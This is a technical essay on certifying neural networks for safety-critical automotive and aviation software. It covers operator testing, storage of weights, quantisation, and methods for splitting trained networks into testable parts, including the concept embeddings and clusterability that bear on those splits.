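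Many developers don't test operators at all. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects and found that 68 per cent had no unit tests. In a sample of 363 projects with unit tests, more than 70 per cent of the tests concerned layers or utilities, such as functions for loading data. About half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, often by comparing shapes or allowing a tolerance, while only 5 per cent checked internal variables such as weights.

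These figures may overstate how many projects are tested. Wang and colleagues counted a project as tested if it had a Python file with "test" in its name or path, but in machine learning a file called `test.py` often only measures a model's accuracy. All the projects also used the TensorFlow library, and many came from researchers, so the figures are weak evidence about suppliers of safety-critical software. They do show that the developers who write unit tests already treat layers as units.

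### Agreeing on what an operator computes

The reliability of a reference value depends on how precisely the operator is defined. ONNX describes its operators in text and formulas, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that it still lacks a formal semantics, a mathematically exact account of what each model means. *TorchLean* (2026) adds that an operator's meaning depends on which version of the operator set a file uses. Two programmers could both follow the ONNX documentation and produce convolutions that differ at the edge of the image.

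A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a safety-related profile of the format to remove such ambiguities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* called the group "still embryonic" in January 2025. By 2026 the group had produced some results. *Dependable AI*, Critical Software's account of its own work in the group, lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the members and announces two accepted papers. The first specifies each operator both mathematically and as an implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the mathematics. The second does the same for the graph that connects the operators. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn still spoke of initial results, so developers cannot yet treat the profile as a finished standard.

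Not everyone in aviation wants to use it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) finds the approach promising but argues that it depends on qualified tools, which developers have shown to be reliable enough for certification. It also objects that rigid definitions of the algorithms rule out optimisation for particular hardware. This objection seems weaker if developers use the SONNX implementation only as a source of correct answers, as Critical Software suggests, because they can then optimise their own code freely and test it against those answers. However, they lose the proof that the two programs always agree, because the tests cover only selected inputs.

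### Where to put the weights

If the operators are code, the weights still need a place in the development documents. Developers can write them into the source code as constants. This is simple, but every retraining changes the source code, so the team has to rebuild and retest the program. Code reviews and traceability also have to cover the constants, and no reviewer can trace a single weight, such as 0.0317, to a requirement.

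ISO 26262 distinguishes configuration data, which control the software build, from calibration data, which supply values after the build, such as the idle speed of an engine. Weights in a separate file resemble calibration data. Developers have to specify the permitted values of such data, verify them and guard against accidental changes. They can do this properly for an idle speed because they can test the engine at both ends of the range. Requiring every weight to lie between −3 and 3 would catch a corrupted file, but a network with weights in that range could still behave in almost any way.

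DO-178C has a similar category, the parameter data item, for files that influence software without changing its executable code. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reject this category for neural networks. They read the standard as requiring developers to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they consider practical for small tables but impossible for large networks. The helicopter project nevertheless stores its weights in a parameter data item. Its developers design the algorithm in a modelling tool and extract the weights with a script.

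The objection is more serious for networks with more inputs. If a network has three inputs, testers can work through the permitted ranges in small steps and get a fair picture of all its behaviour. A colour image of 128×128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and for a network that takes such images, the objection to approving the weights on their own looks decisive.

Dmitriev and colleagues prefer to treat the trained model as design data. Training happens at the system level, and the software team receives the finished model as its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. This follows the aviation supplement DO-331, which allows a model to serve as low-level requirements. The approach suits a network quite well because the model consists of simple arithmetic, although the team may have to add a written specification for things like matrix operations. The team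 then checks that the code computes what the model specifies. A team that uses the model as design data can still choose any of the storage options, including shipping the weights in a separate file.

| Place for the weights | What the team has to verify | Difficulty with a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Constants in the source code | The code, including the constants, after every retraining | Nobody can review the constants or trace them to requirements |
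| Calibration data (ISO 26262) | Permitted values, correctness, protection against accidental change | Limits on single weights do not limit behaviour |
| Parameter data item (DO-178C) | That the file is correct and complete, including the behaviour it causes | Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible |
| Design data (DO-178C with DO-331) | That the code matches the model and, from level C upwards, that the model itself is accurate, consistent and traceable | Reviewers cannot understand the model |

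### A runway-sign classifier at level D

Classifying the trained model as design data is attractive mainly because DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at level D, which covers failures with minor effects. If the model is a low-level requirement, developers working at that level don't have to trace its weights to anything.

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, applies this to a hypothetical system that reads airport signs. A camera captures images as the aircraft taxis, and a neural network draws a box around each sign and labels it as mandatory or informative. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the sign. In the level D version, the system only reads the text aloud to a pilot who can already see the sign. A version that could brake the aircraft would be level C, and one that steered an aircraft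 without a pilot would be level B or A.

The network is YOLO v2, an earlier relative of the detector in Hawkins's stop-sign example. It has to find more than 95 per cent of signs between 10 and 30 pixels high and process each image within 100 milliseconds. The team generated 500 images with a flight simulator and took about 50 real ones from cockpit videos on YouTube. On the combined test images, the network scored above 99 per cent.

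The team met eight of the 11 relevant DO-178C development and verification objectives at level D with fairly conventional work. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, and colleagues reviewed the images and the other requirements for accuracy and consistency. Testers checked the network on normal images and on abnormal ones, such as dark scenes or objects that have text but are not signs. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements so a reviewer could see whether each requirement had tests.

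The study did not cover the other three objectives, which concern the software architecture, loading the program onto the flight computer and showing that it works there. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that conventional methods are enough for these. That may be true, but these objectives concern the inference code most directly. All the tests ran on a PC, so the study provides evidence about requirements and data, but hardly any about the operators that would run on the flight computer.

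The test results also need some caution. The team calls its score precision but calculates it as correct detections divided by the number of signs present, so extra boxes around things that are not signs don't lower it. In the dark or foggy test images, reporting no sign counted as correct, so a network that never reported anything would pass every abnormal test. That network would fail on the normal images, but those tests would not detect occasional false alarms. The team also examined failures on the test images, improved the training data and tested again. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation on the same test set needs careful control, because developers can end up fitting the model to the test.

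The exemption does not apply at level C and above. Developers have to verify the low-level requirements, which means reviewing a model that people cannot read, and show that the tests cover those requirements. They also have to measure structural coverage, even though a single random input can execute all the inference code. Dmitriev and colleagues present several possible substitutes as ideas under evaluation. These include new coverage measures for networks, large numbers of simulated scenarios, monitors that flag unusual neuron activations in flight, and combining dissimilar components so that each needs only level D.

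### From the trained model to the deployed one

Treating operators as units assumes that the deployed program contains the operators the team tested, which is often false. A compiler may combine a convolution and the ReLU after it into one function so that the computer doesn't have to store the intermediate image. Cima and colleagues describe this technique, called operator fusion, as a common way to save memory and time. After fusion, the convolution that passed its unit test is no longer a separate piece of the program. The team can either test the fused function as a new unit, which means testing every combination the compiler produces, or gather evidence that the compiler fuses operators correctly.

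Even without fusion, libraries often contain several algorithms for the same operator and choose the fastest one for the hardware and image size. Converting a model between tools can also change how an operator handles image edges, what a default setting means or how the input is encoded. Some operators change by design, such as dropout, which disables random neurons during training and does nothing in use.

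Quantisation is a more serious problem for the division because it changes the weights and the code together. It replaces the 32-bit numbers of the trained network with small integers, which many embedded processors handle much faster. In the scheme that Cima and colleagues explain, a number x between α and β becomes the n-bit integer

Q(x) = round(x / s) − z, with s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1),

and the computer recovers an approximate value as s · (Q(x) + z). The step size s determines how much detail survives, and z shifts the scale.

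Suppose the sensor network's inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, have to fit into four bits, so s is 1/15 and z can be 0. The readings 0.52 and 0.48 differ by 0.04, as do 0.52 and 0.56. The first pair becomes 8 and 7, and the network outputs a difference of 1/15, or about 0.067. Both readings in the second pair become 8, and the network outputs a difference of 0. If the system raises an alarm at 0.05, the first pair causes a false alarm even though every operator has done its integer arithmetic correctly. With eight bits, the error in the difference would never exceed 0.004, which may or may not be small enough.

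In static quantisation, developers choose α and β by running the network on sample data and recording the values that occur. An unusual scene on the road can then produce values outside the recorded range, which the software cuts off. Pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little, also changes the function the network computes, and usually involves further training. Cima and colleagues compare pruning to deleting dead code (code that never runs), but leave open whether the comparison would be acceptable under DO-178C.

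The team therefore has to show how the deployed model f′ relates to the trained model f. Cima and colleagues set out conditions of decreasing strength:

1. f′(x) = f(x) for every permitted input x.
2. The distance between f′(x) and f(x) stays below a small number ε for every permitted input.
3. The two models agree, or stay close, on average over the inputs expected in operation.

If the first condition holds, all evidence about the trained model's outputs carries over, but rounding usually prevents it from holding. Under the second condition, the team can carry over error limits by adding the maximum difference between the two versions. For example, if the trained battery estimator is never wrong by more than 2 per cent and the deployed version never differs from it by more than 0.5 per cent, the deployed version is never wrong by more than 2.5 per cent. The second condition is less useful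 for a detector with a threshold, because a score that moves from 0.501 to 0.499 can make the detector miss a stop sign.

The third condition is the easiest to test but the least reassuring. The models could agree on 99.9 per cent of images and still disagree on most of the foggy ones. Comparing accuracy scores is even less reassuring, because two models that are each right on 95 per cent of the test images can disagree on as many as 10 per cent of them if they fail on different images. A tester should compare the two models image by image and look at where they differ.

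Cima and colleagues conclude that the team should do pruning and quantisation during training where possible and test the trained model. It should then analyse what conversion changed, and repeat on the deployed system any measurements whose results it cannot carry over with confidence. Evidence from the deployed system does not require proof that all the training hardware and software works correctly. Such a proof is probably hopeless, because training relies on graphics processors with secret internals and on enormous libraries (TensorFlow had more than 9,500 C++ files in April 2021). However, flight hardware processes large test sets slowly, because its designers built it to handle one camera stream in real time.

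### Correct code with the wrong weights

Even if the deployed model matches the trained one exactly, both can be wrong. Suppose training had set the weight from h₂ to the output of the sensor network to 0 instead of 1. The network would then compute max(0, x₁ − x₂). For readings of 0.3 and 0.8, it would output 0, indicating perfect agreement even though the readings differ by 0.5. The dense layer and ReLU would still pass all their unit tests. A checksum would confirm that the file contains the weights training produced, and the faulty weight would pass any sensible range check.

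Weights can be wrong because of the training data, because training stopped too early, or because of a fault in the training program, which never becomes part of the product. Wang and colleagues describe a developer whose model for predicting match results always reported an error of zero and an accuracy of 100 per cent. His error formula always gives zero when a network has only one output, so training had nothing to correct. Unit tests of the inference code could not have found this fault, but a unit test of the error formula would have.

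To find the fault in the sensor network, a tester has to run the complete network with the second reading higher than the first. Because the code has passed its own tests, the tester can conclude from the failure that the weights are wrong, but can't tell which ones. Since the weights are in one undivided file, the team can only retrain the network, replace the whole file and repeat every test that depended on it.

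## Splitting a trained network into smaller parts

If a network's weights could be divided into parts with separate functions, a team could replace one part instead of the whole file and repeat only the tests that concern it. Engineers can split a network between earlier and later layers, or between the neurons that serve one output and those that serve another. Each split creates an interface, and engineers cannot write a requirement for a part unless they know what the values at its interface should be.

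### Backbones, heads and blocks of layers

The coarsest cut separates the backbone from the heads. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a chain of calculations:

h₀(x) = x

hₖ(x) = φₖ(hₖ₋₁(x)) for each layer k from 1 to n

z(x) = g(hₙ(x))

Here x is the input, φₖ is the calculation in layer k, and g is the head, which turns the last layer's values into one score per class. In a network with two heads, both receive hₙ(x).

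Requirements for a head's output are fairly easy to write. The pedestrian head's output, for example, is the pedestrian detector's output, so the same requirements apply to both. Testing a head alone is harder because its input may be thousands of numbers with no stated meaning, so a tester can't write a test case such as "pedestrian in fog" for it directly. The tester has to run images of pedestrians in fog through the backbone first, and either part could then cause a wrong answer. The backbone is harder to specify than the heads because its only requirement is that the heads perform well.

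The split is still useful when the software changes. If the team freezes the backbone and retrains only the pedestrian head, the lane head computes exactly what it did before, so its test report remains valid. If the team retrains the backbone, it has to retest every head.

A team can also cut between any two layers. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives a formula for inserting a new module g after layer l of a network f with L layers:

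f′ = f(1:l) ∘ g ∘ f(l+1:L)

The functions here are applied from left to right, contrary to the usual convention. The old layers can keep their weights. A network with 50 layers can be cut between layers in 49 places, and the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them. Lee and colleagues consider it unclear whether the boundaries between layers correspond to anything meaningful. In the small sensor network, a cut after the middle layer passes on h₁ and h₂, which have clear meanings only because somebody chose those weights by hand.

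The best available requirement for a block of layers in a trained network is probably that it return the same values as it did before for the same inputs. Testing this would catch a corrupted file or a faulty conversion, but it can't show that the earlier values were right.

### One part for each output class

Lengthwise cuts divide a network by its outputs, which already have names. In a network that classifies road signs, one part could recognise stop signs and another yield signs. Each part receives the whole image and returns a score for its class, so its interface is the network's usual input and a number with a clear meaning. The engineer who wrote the requirements for the whole classifier can write them for the parts too. For example, Hawkins's requirement to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames already concerns a single class. The idea dates back to at least 1995, when work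 cited in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) turned a problem with N classes into N two-class problems.

The hard part is finding out which neurons belong to which class. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, build on a procedure they first developed for feed-forward networks with only dense layers. The procedure runs training images of one class through the network and records the value of each neuron. It keeps a neuron if its value is positive for even one image, and otherwise deletes it along with its incoming and outgoing weights.

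Convolutional layers need different treatment because they use the same kernel at every position in the image, so deleting a weight for one position would delete it for all of them. The procedure therefore leaves the kernel unchanged and records the output positions that never become positive for the class.

A part built this way labels almost any image as its own class, because the procedure has deleted whatever served the other classes. Pan and Rajan therefore add images from the other classes, about as many in total as from the part's own class, and restore the neurons these images activate. For a part based on 1,000 images in a network with 200 classes, this means about five images from each of the other 199. That may be enough for sorting photographs, but a stop-sign part's ability to reject the most similar sign would then depend on about five images.

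The last step keeps the output neuron for the part's own class and merges all the others into a single output for "anything else", whose incoming weights are the averages of the old ones. It then works backwards through the layers and deletes neurons that serve only the merged output. Averaging can lose information. If a neuron's weights into three other classes are 2, −1 and −1, the average is 0, so strong evidence for one of those classes no longer counts against the part's own class.

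Pan and Rajan tested the procedure on nine combinations of networks and image collections. After they recombined all the parts, accuracy fell by an average of 1.77 percentage points, with individual losses from 0.1 to 6.7 points. Some of the original networks were inaccurate, and those for 200 classes were right only about a third of the time. The parts were also large. Their average overlap with the full network was 0.63 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements two sets share by the total number of distinct elements in the two sets. If each part is simply a subset of the network, the average part contains 63 per cent of it.

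Parts from different image collections combined less well, with an average accuracy loss of 7.63 per cent compared with training a new network. Pan and Rajan attribute this to the procedure, which had contrasted each part only with classes from its own collection. A requirement that a part "recognises stop signs" therefore means that it can tell stop signs from the other classes in its training data.

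*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, including Pan and Rajan, 2022) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and use the same weights at every step. Their usual activation functions, tanh and sigmoid, rarely give exactly zero, so instead of looking for inactive neurons, the procedure compares a neuron's typical value on examples of the class with its typical value on other examples. A part has one set of neurons for all steps in the "rolled" variant and a separate set for each step in the "unrolled" variant. The unrolled variant proved necessary for networks that produce more than one output.

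When Imtiaz and colleagues recombined the parts of 60 recurrent networks, accuracy fell by 0.6 per cent on average and translation quality was practically unchanged. Accuracy fell more when they built new networks from selected parts (2.38 per cent) or replaced parts (7.16 per cent).

### Training a network so that it comes apart

If ordinary training makes each neuron contribute to many classes, the parts of a split network should be large and overlap. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Modularizing while Training* that parts from an early post-training method retained 76 per cent of the weights, and that parts from a later one, CNNSplitter, retained 57 per cent of the convolution kernels. Their own method, MwT, changes the training so that each class uses fewer kernels and shares fewer of them with other classes.

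MwT attaches a small extra layer, called a mask generator, to each convolutional layer. For every image, the mask generator assigns each kernel a number from 0 up to 1, and the network multiplies the kernel's output by that number. A 0 switches the kernel off for that image. Training then minimises the sum

L = L_ce + α · L_ch + β · L_cp,

where L_ce measures classification errors and α and β set the importance of the other terms. The cohesion loss L_ch is 1 minus the average similarity between the masks of images from the same class. The coupling loss L_cp is the average similarity between the masks of images from different classes. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks in the same proportions and 0 for masks that have no active kernel in common.

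Suppose a layer has three kernels, and two images of stop signs produce the masks (0.8, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is 0.64 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.8, so this pair gives a cohesion loss of 0.2, and training pushes the masks closer together. An image of a yield sign with the mask (0, 0, 0.5) has a similarity of 0 to both, so the coupling loss is already at its minimum.

After training, the part for each class contains the kernels that are active for more than 90 per cent of that class's training images. Across four combinations of networks and image collections, average accuracy was 92.7 per cent with ordinary training, 91.5 per cent with MwT and 89.8 per cent with CNNSplitter. MwT's parts kept only about 15 per cent of the kernels, but training took twice as long as usual.

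The 91.5 per cent figure is for the network before anyone extracts the parts. Developers reuse parts by merging their kernels, adding a new output layer and training the result for a few more rounds. This extra training takes little compute, but it changes the weights, so earlier tests of the separate parts no longer apply.

Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, avoid both the masks and the extra training. Their method, MODA, works directly on the activations of neurons, or on the average activation of each channel in a convolutional layer. It minimises

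L = L_ce + α · L_aff + β · L_dis + γ · L_com.

The affinity loss L_aff falls when images of the same class activate similar neurons, and the dispersion loss L_dis falls when images of different classes activate different ones. The compactness loss L_com is the average sum of the activations and pushes small activations towards zero. A neuron belongs to the part for a class if it is active for at least 90 per cent of that class's training images.

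Ngo and colleagues ran a comparison using the VGG16 network design and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. They built new classifiers from selected parts, covering from two classes to all of them, and averaged the accuracy. GradSplitter and INCITE are methods that divide a network after ordinary training.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Size of a part, CIFAR-10 | Overlap of two parts, CIFAR-10 |
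|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 95.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| MwT without extra training | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% | 51.0% |

Size and overlap are shares of all the weights in the original network. MwT's parts are large, even though they keep few kernels, because each contains a full copy of the dense layers. The accuracy comparison puts MwT at a disadvantage because Qi and colleagues designed it for use with extra training, but it does show how poorly MwT's parts perform without that training. MODA's parts are not always tiny either. In a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-100, they contained 23 per cent of the weights.

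The overlap of 1.4 per cent is about half of a part, because a part has only 2.7 per cent of the weights. Two parts share on average more than 99 per cent of a layer's weights in the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15 per cent in the last three. MODA therefore produces something like a backbone with ten narrow heads, and writing a requirement for the early layers is as hard as before the split.

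Replacing a part can also affect the others. Ngo and colleagues replaced single parts of weak networks with parts from stronger ones and trained a small extra layer to put the scores on a common scale. Accuracy on the replaced class rose by about 12 per cent on average. Replacing the part for deer in one network also raised accuracy on the other nine classes by 10 points, while replacing the part for the digit 3 in another network lowered accuracy on the other digits by 0.7 points. A safety team would have to retest every class after such a repair.

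Two methods from 2026 don't tie parts to classes. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides a layer into equal blocks of neurons and trains the network to use one block per input while keeping all the blocks in use. The choice depends on which block responds most strongly, and class labels don't directly affect it. Someone therefore has to find out which inputs a block handles before writing a requirement for it.

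*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracts parts from a network trained on several arithmetic rules, including one part each for addition, multiplication and squaring. The parts can be chained without retraining to compute a(a + b), which allows two different chains because it also equals a² + ab. These are the most unit-like parts in this literature because "return a + b" is a complete requirement, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for the steps in recognising a stop sign from a camera image.

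### From reuse to a safety argument

The class-wise methods were designed for reuse and replacement. Someone who needs three classes out of ten can ship a smaller network, or swap a weak part for a better one, without training from scratch. For that purpose, a decomposition succeeds if the average accuracy stays high. Lee and colleagues object that test accuracy is measured on only a sparse sample of the possible inputs, and that a safety argument would also need several other things.

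The team would need to show that the parts it tests are the software that runs in the car. If the car runs the original network, testing an extracted stop-sign part gives evidence about a different program, and the team has to compare the two, as it would compare a trained model with its quantised version. If the car runs the recombined parts, the tests apply directly, but the team has to accept their lower accuracy.

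It would also need a selection rule that protects rare cases. Suppose a kernel responds only to stop signs half covered by snow, which make up 2 per cent of the training images. A threshold of 90 per cent removes that kernel from the stop-sign part, and the average accuracy hardly changes. Pan and Rajan's rule would keep the kernel, but the parts would be larger.

Some requirements don't belong to any class. Hawkins's network must place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and a network that outputs steering commands has no classes. Before the team treats two parts as separate evidence, it also has to test whether they are independent and whether retraining produces the same parts.

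With MwT and MODA, developers decide before training that there will be one part per class. This helps a safety case because it partly answers the Johner Institute's objection to dividing software into units afterwards. However, the parts still lack the independent development that Salay and colleagues expect of a unit.

### Cutting where a layer carries a human concept

A part for speed-limit signs could pass all its tests without reading the number, for example by recognising the typical background of such signs. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) suggest dividing a trained network at a layer whose values can be translated into human concepts, such as the digits on a sign, so that engineers can see the intermediate steps.

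The translation relies on a concept embedding. A concept embedding of "3" is a list of weights, one for each output of a layer. Multiplying each output by its weight and adding the results gives a score that is high when the image contains a 3 and low when it doesn't. Geometrically, the embedding is a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and a threshold along it separates images with a 3 from images without one. For a layer with three neurons and the embedding (0, 1, −1), the outputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) give a score of 0.8 and the outputs (0.7, 0.3, 0.6) give −0.3. To find the weights, researchers label some images and train this small linear model on them, without changing the network.

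If the network were split this way, each value passed between the parts would indicate the strength of a statement such as "there is a 3 at this position". A traffic engineer with no knowledge of neural networks could then write requirements for both parts. The earlier part must find the digits, and the later part must report a limit of 30 when a 3 stands to the left of a 0 on a speed-limit sign.

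Schwalbe and Schels describe six steps, which a team can repeat on the resulting parts:

1. Find the concepts that the network has learned.
2. Prune it radically, so that the later parts are smaller and have fewer neurons in common.
3. Locate the interface between the layers that produce the concepts and those that interpret them.
4. Split the network there.
5. Evaluate the result and retrain some or all of it if necessary.
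6. Carry out the safety assessment on the smaller parts.

The split looks like the most difficult step. A concept embedding reads information out of a layer, but the later layers receive all of that layer's values, including information that no named concept covers. If the team lets all the values through, most of the interface remains unexplained. If it passes on only the named concepts, the later part loses information it may have relied on, and the retraining in step 5 has to make up for the loss. The retrained network may use its neurons differently, so the team would have to check the concepts again.

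Schwalbe and Schels's template for a safety case divides the claim that the system is acceptably safe into an argument about the development process and an argument about the product. They put modularization in the process argument, as a strategy for overly complex networks. According to research they cite, the effort of arguing for a network's safety grows exponentially with its size. The product argument relies on tests with representative data, robustness to small input changes, and evidence that the network uses the right concepts and relations. Concept analysis supports the claim about concepts. A successful split would therefore mainly show that the developers kept the problem manageable, and they would still need evidence that each part does its job.

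The experiment used a classifier that was 98.2 per cent accurate on 15 classes from a German traffic-sign dataset. The concepts were the digits on five types of speed-limit sign. Schwalbe and Schels looked for them in the third convolutional layer, in windows of 3×4 positions, because a single position covers too little of the image to distinguish some digits. A 3 and a 5, for example, have the same lower half.

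They scored each embedding by dividing the area where the predicted and true locations of the digit overlap by the total area that either covers, pooled over all test images. The score depended heavily on the loss function, and on whether they had first trained the embedding on a simpler task, telling windows with the digit from windows without it. For the digit 3, the average scores over ten runs were:

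| Loss function | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap of digit and background areas | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| The same, weighted and with a smoother target | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| The overlap score itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the predicted and true areas are the same size, the best score of 0.473 means that about 64 per cent of each overlaps the other. This is decent evidence that the layer contains information about the digit, though a later part that received only this output would often get the digit's position somewhat wrong. The embeddings were also sparse, since setting more than half of their weights to zero did no harm.

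Schwalbe and Schels tested the embedding but did not prune the classifier, split it or retrain the pieces, so their results can't show how much accuracy would be lost in a split or whether the smaller parts would be easier to assess. They also chose an easy case, since the digits on road signs have a standard shape and position. They named pedestrian detection as the next step, with concepts such as heads and feet.

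In her doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Schwalbe (2022) improved concept embeddings and applied them to modern object detectors. She used them to check whether related concepts have related embeddings, to build simpler, inspectable models that imitate the network, and to monitor rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" while the network runs, which exposed a substantial number of errors. All three uses leave the network in one piece, so engineers can write requirements about eyes and obstacles but can't assign them to separate parts of the network.

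## Testing whether a part of a network behaves as a unit

Methods for splitting a network produce parts even if the network has no meaningful ones. High accuracy after recombining the parts doesn't show that they are meaningful, because accuracy describes the whole network. Testing a single candidate part therefore requires turning the four conditions for a unit into checks that an engineer can run on it. The neuron h₁ of the sensor network is a convenient candidate.

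| Check | How to run it | Result for h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody write a requirement for the part's output? | Write a description and use it to predict the output on new inputs | Passes: "how far x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero" |
| Does removing the part impair only its own function? | Fix its output at zero or at its average and repeat all the tests | Passes: only inputs with x₁ above x₂ give wrong results |
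| Does the same part appear after retraining? | Retrain with another random seed and look for a counterpart | Fails if training produces g₁ and g₂ instead |
| Does its meaning hold on unfamiliar inputs? | Repeat the first check on inputs unlike those used to find the part | Passes for any two numbers |

(The random seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights.)

The other version of the sensor network, with the neurons g₁ and g₂, does worse. Removing g₁ leaves 2g₂ − 1, which is wrong for every permitted pair of readings except 0 and 1. This version is also wrong on unfamiliar inputs. If a faulty sensor sends the readings 0 and 2, this version outputs 3, while the first network outputs the correct distance of 2.

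### Swapping and rescaling neurons

Before looking for a part in a retrained network, engineers have to decide what would count as finding it. They can't rely on a neuron's position. If we swap h₁ and h₂ together with their weights, neuron 1 now computes how far x₂ exceeds x₁, but the network's output stays the same. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same function.

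The size of a neuron's output is no help either. Suppose we double the weights into h₁ and halve the weight out of it:

h₁′ = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) = 2h₁

y = ½h₁′ + h₂ = h₁ + h₂

With readings of 0.8 and 0.3, doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight raises its value from 0.5 to 1 but leaves the output at 0.5. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that neurons in any network of this simple layered kind can be reordered without changing the output, and that neurons in ReLU networks can also be rescaled. The scaling factor can be any positive number, provided the bias is scaled with the incoming weights. A requirement such as "neuron 1 never exceeds 1" may therefore lose its meaning after retraining, because neuron 1 may have a different role or scale.

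Engineers can correct for both symmetries by scaling every neuron to a standard size and then pairing the neurons of two networks by similarity instead of position. This would pair h₂ with g₂, whose incoming weights are identical. But the only partner left for h₁ is g₁, which is above zero for almost every permitted input. When training has found different solutions, a neuron in one network may have no counterpart in the other, even after these corrections.

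### Why one neuron responds to several things

The neurons of the sensor network are unusually easy to describe. In larger networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a stop sign). The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Suppose two neurons, n₁ and n₂, have to represent three things that rarely appear together. A stop sign produces the values (1, 0), a cyclist produces (0, 1) and a bus produces (1, 1). The next layer can tell them apart:

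stop sign = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

cyclist = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

bus = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

When only one of these objects is in view, one of these outputs is 1 and the others are 0. If a stop sign and a cyclist appear together, their values add up to (1, 1) and the network reports a bus. This arrangement causes few errors if the combination is rare, but that combination may matter to a safety engineer.

Neuron n₁ fails two checks. It responds to both stop signs and buses, so no requirement about a single kind of object fits it. Removing it also damages two functions, because the network then misses stop signs and labels buses as cyclists.

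Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form of the hypothesis:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the list of a layer's values, each f is the direction that represents one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the a's are zero for any one input, and m is much larger than the number of neurons. If this is right, the best candidates for parts are directions or groups of connections, and single neurons will mostly be poor candidates.

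### Groups of strongly connected neurons

Early work on the question looked for groups of neurons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each connection is as strong as the absolute value of its weight. They divided the neurons into 12 clusters and scored the division by the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

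W is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol, is the sum of the strengths of all the connections at each neuron in the cluster. A low score means the clusters are fairly self-contained, and the worst possible score for 12 clusters is 12. Untrained networks with four layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86 per cent of an average cluster's connection strength led out of it.

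Training usually lowered the score. To test whether a few large weights alone explained this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and compared each network with its shuffled copies. Well-known image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies, but smaller image networks often were not. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

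A good score is also weak evidence about function. In the sensor network, h₁ and h₂ do opposite jobs but look identical in the graph, because the graph ignores the signs of the weights. Rescaling a neuron also changes the score. If we divide the sensor network into x₁, x₂ and h₁ on one side and h₂ and y on the other, the n-cut is 1.03. If we then double the weights into h₁ and halve the weight out of it, the same division scores 0.79, although the network still computes the same thing. (Filan and colleagues normalised the weights when they trained networks to be more clusterable.) *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) similarly notes that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from the functional modularity that engineers want.

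### Removing a part

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have specific functions. They split each cluster by layer, removed one piece at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. For each piece, they also removed 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer for comparison.

More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict. In an ImageNet network with the VGG-16 design, removing a typical cluster did about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group. In a smaller VGG network, removing a typical cluster derived from the weights did only about half as much damage as removing a random group.

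The clusters also didn't correspond to the network's output classes. If a cluster handled only stop signs, removing it would damage that class much more than the others. Hod and colleagues measured the difference between the most and least damaged classes, and it was smaller on average for the clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method. The clusters corresponded somewhat better to features of the image. In many cases, a single artificial image could excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group. Hod and colleagues see their method as a way to find groups worth examining, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

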